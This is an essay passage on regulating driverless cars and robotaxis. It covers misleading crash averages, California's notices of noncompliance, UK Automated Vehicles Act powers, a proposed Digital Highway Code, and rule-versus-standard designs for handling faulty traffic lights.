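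Even an accurately measured average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in both ordinary and unusual conditions. A robotaxi has 1.24 per million in ordinary conditions but 400 per million in unusual ones, which make up one mile in every 10,000. The unusual miles add only 0.04 to its overall rate, which comes to 1.28. Overall, the robotaxi crashes 68% less often than people do, even though it crashes 100 times as often as they do in unusual conditions. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that any real robotaxi is like this, but the published average would not reveal it if one were.

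Many failures also cause no crash. Streetsblog USA points out that the crash figures leave out cars that block ambulances or bicycle lanes. If a blocked ambulance crew arrives four minutes late, the delay is not counted as a collision.

If robotaxis prevent thousands of serious injuries, holding them back because they misread cones could leave more people hurt. That is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but a poor reason to leave their faults uncorrected. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that nobody dismisses an air crash because planes are safer than cars. Investigators find out what went wrong, which is partly why planes are so safe. Britain will have similar investigators for automated vehicles. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, they will look for causes and make recommendations without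 assigning blame.

### Notices in place of tickets

A police officer who sees a robotaxi run a red light can tell that it did something wrong without consulting crash statistics. Until recently, though, Californian officers could do little about it because a traffic citation had to go to a licensed driver. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but could not issue a citation because the car had no human driver.

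Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews each notice, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to fix. If the problem continues, the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The same regulations let emergency officials order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, and set standards for the staff who assist cars remotely.

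The notices carry no fine or penalty points, as Popular Science explains. Waymo owed $65,065 for 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, because parking fines go to a vehicle's registered owner, but under the new system it would owe nothing for driving through a red light. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compares the notices to the way regulators treat power stations, whose permits they can suspend after repeated breaches. The comparison fits because a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly trouble a company of Waymo's size, while losing its permit would stop its business.

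A ticket is meant to make one driver more careful, whereas a notice records a fault that every car with the same software may share and is sent to the only people who can correct it. How well this works will depend on whether officers write the notices and whether the department acts on them before a fault causes harm.

British regulators will have stronger powers. After an infraction, the minister may fine the responsible company, suspend its authorisation, or order it to make similar infractions less likely. The maximum fine may depend on the company's turnover. The minister may also require the company to compensate road users for loss, damage, and "inconvenience or annoyance", which resembles the German duty not to hinder or annoy others. But the minister can require compensation only if the car committed an infraction or the company broke a regulatory requirement. Someone left waiting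 in a side road because a taxi closed a gap gets no compensation, since closing the gap is lawful.

The United States has no national equivalent. States license drivers and enforce traffic law, while the federal government regulates vehicles, and a driverless car is in a sense both driver and vehicle. Streetsblog USA reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency services. Later that month, the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. What those standards cover will determine how much the states can leave to the agency. A standard that covered only braking and lane-keeping would be easy to test, but it would not have prevented most of Waymo's failures with buses, officers and cones.

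### A highway code for machines

Engineers often say they would follow the rules if somebody wrote them down. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) quotes one who said "Tell me in advance!" and complained that courts work out who is liable after a crash, which he considered useless for a robotic car.

In 2019 John McDermid and other researchers, writing with a company developing self-driving cars, proposed a Digital Highway Code. It would be a public, machine-readable and complete set of traffic laws, driving codes and conventions. It would specify, for instance, when a car may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction and when it may go through a faulty traffic light.

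Britain is starting to put local traffic rules into a form that cars can use. Local authorities set speed limits, bus-lane hours, parking bays and road closures through traffic regulation orders, and have kept many of these on paper or in incompatible systems. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require authorities to supply the orders in a common digital format, which the government can publish. With that data, a car could use a bus lane once it opens to other traffic at seven, even if a tree hides the sign. The data would help much less with a lane that a road crew closed ten minutes ago.

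Speed limits and bus lanes suit a database because an authority has already set them, but conventions don't, since they change and no authority sets them. An official who tried to enter the headlight flash would have to choose between what the Code permits and what drivers mean by it. Entering the drivers' meaning would give official approval to a practice that the Code discourages because it can cause crashes. No one could therefore make the database "complete", as the proposal describes it.

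Tennant and colleagues worry more generally that software could flatten the layers of road rules by putting them all into one program. They describe these layers as running from what physics allows, through what the law requires and the Code advises, to what people tend to do. The layers often disagree, and road users, police and courts deal with the conflicts as they arise. A single program could harden rules that are now soft and standardise behaviour across places with different customs.

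A simple program either allows or forbids a car to mount an empty pavement to let an ambulance through. It leaves out both the Highway Code's mild advice against the manoeuvre and a police officer's discretion to overlook it.

The prediction now looks only partly right. Software does not have to treat rules as all or nothing, because it can rank them and give advice less weight than law. Learned driving policies can also pick up differences between cities, so standardisation is less likely than it seemed in 2021. Hardening is still a real possibility, particularly in the software's final checks on a planned path and in a driverless car's records of every breach.

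Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that software could enforce exact minimum distances for following and passing. Such strictness would sometimes be welcome. Cyclists, for example, might be glad if cars always kept a minimum distance when passing them.

Their historical argument is harder to answer. Motoring organisations helped to shape the road rules of the twentieth century, and in American cities people who had always walked in the street came to be called "jaywalkers". Companies could now ask for roads that are easier for their software, with more fencing and more predictable pedestrians. Technical committees that few people follow could write the rules for this. In Britain, Parliament will at least vote on the first Statement of Safety Principles, but later revisions need no vote and take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

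### Three designs at a broken traffic light

An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA calls for the coming federal standards to include clear rules for situations in which ordinary driving rules conflict with something else. Manufacturers would have to identify these situations, then demonstrate what the car does in each and what happens when its confidence drops. The rules would also limit what a remote assistant can authorise and establish who may override the car's normal behaviour. The piece does not draft any of these rules, but its case is sound for the exceptions everybody already knows about, such as school buses, police officers and ambulances. There is little reason, for example, to let each company decide what a school bus's stop arm means.

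A car can apply a rule for an exceptional situation only if it recognises that it is in one. A Waymo that drove between cones at speed may have had a good procedure for roadworks but failed to recognise them. No list of exceptions is complete, so some general instruction has to cover the rest.

If a traffic light stuck on red at three in the morning, most people would wait a few minutes, look carefully and go, even though drivers are not allowed to pass a red light. Rule 176 of the Highway Code advises taking great care and treating the junction as unmarked when the lights are "not working", but it is unclear whether a light that still shines red is "not working".

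If the law consisted of detailed rules, legislators would decide in advance what a car should do when a light stays red. They might let it proceed at walking pace after four minutes if it detects no other traffic. Everyone would know what to expect. But level crossings also show red lights, sometimes for longer than four minutes, and a rule that didn't exclude them could put a car in front of a train.

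Under a general standard, the car would have to do what a careful and competent driver would do. Each company would decide how long its car should wait, so one might choose two minutes and another ten. They would learn only later whether a regulator or a court agreed.

A mixed design would keep the ban on passing a red light but add a narrow exception for when the signal is evidently faulty and a careful and competent driver would proceed. Dutch traffic rules already work similarly, since the general duty not to cause danger or obstruct traffic can override specific rules.

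| Design | Predictability | Room for judgement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | High where a rule fits, poor where none does | Little once the rules exist | Legislators and regulators, beforehand |
| General standard | Low until regulators and courts have decided enough cases | Wide | The company first, then examiners, regulators and courts |
| Rules with a standard for exceptions | High in ordinary driving, lower in exceptions | Mostly confined to the exceptions | Legislators for the rules; the company, then regulators and courts, for the exceptions |

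The mixed design looks best for driverless cars, but whoever programs the car has to decide when the exception applies, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to treat many situations as exceptional. Requiring companies to report every use of the exception would make this easier to catch.

Such reports would also be unusually informative. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year takes about 74 years to cover a million miles, so she might encounter a one-in-a-million-mile situation only once in her life. A fleet that covers two million miles a week would encounter it about twice a week. Regulators could soon have dozens of examples of cars waiting at lights stuck on red, see which waits caused trouble, and write a rule for future cases.
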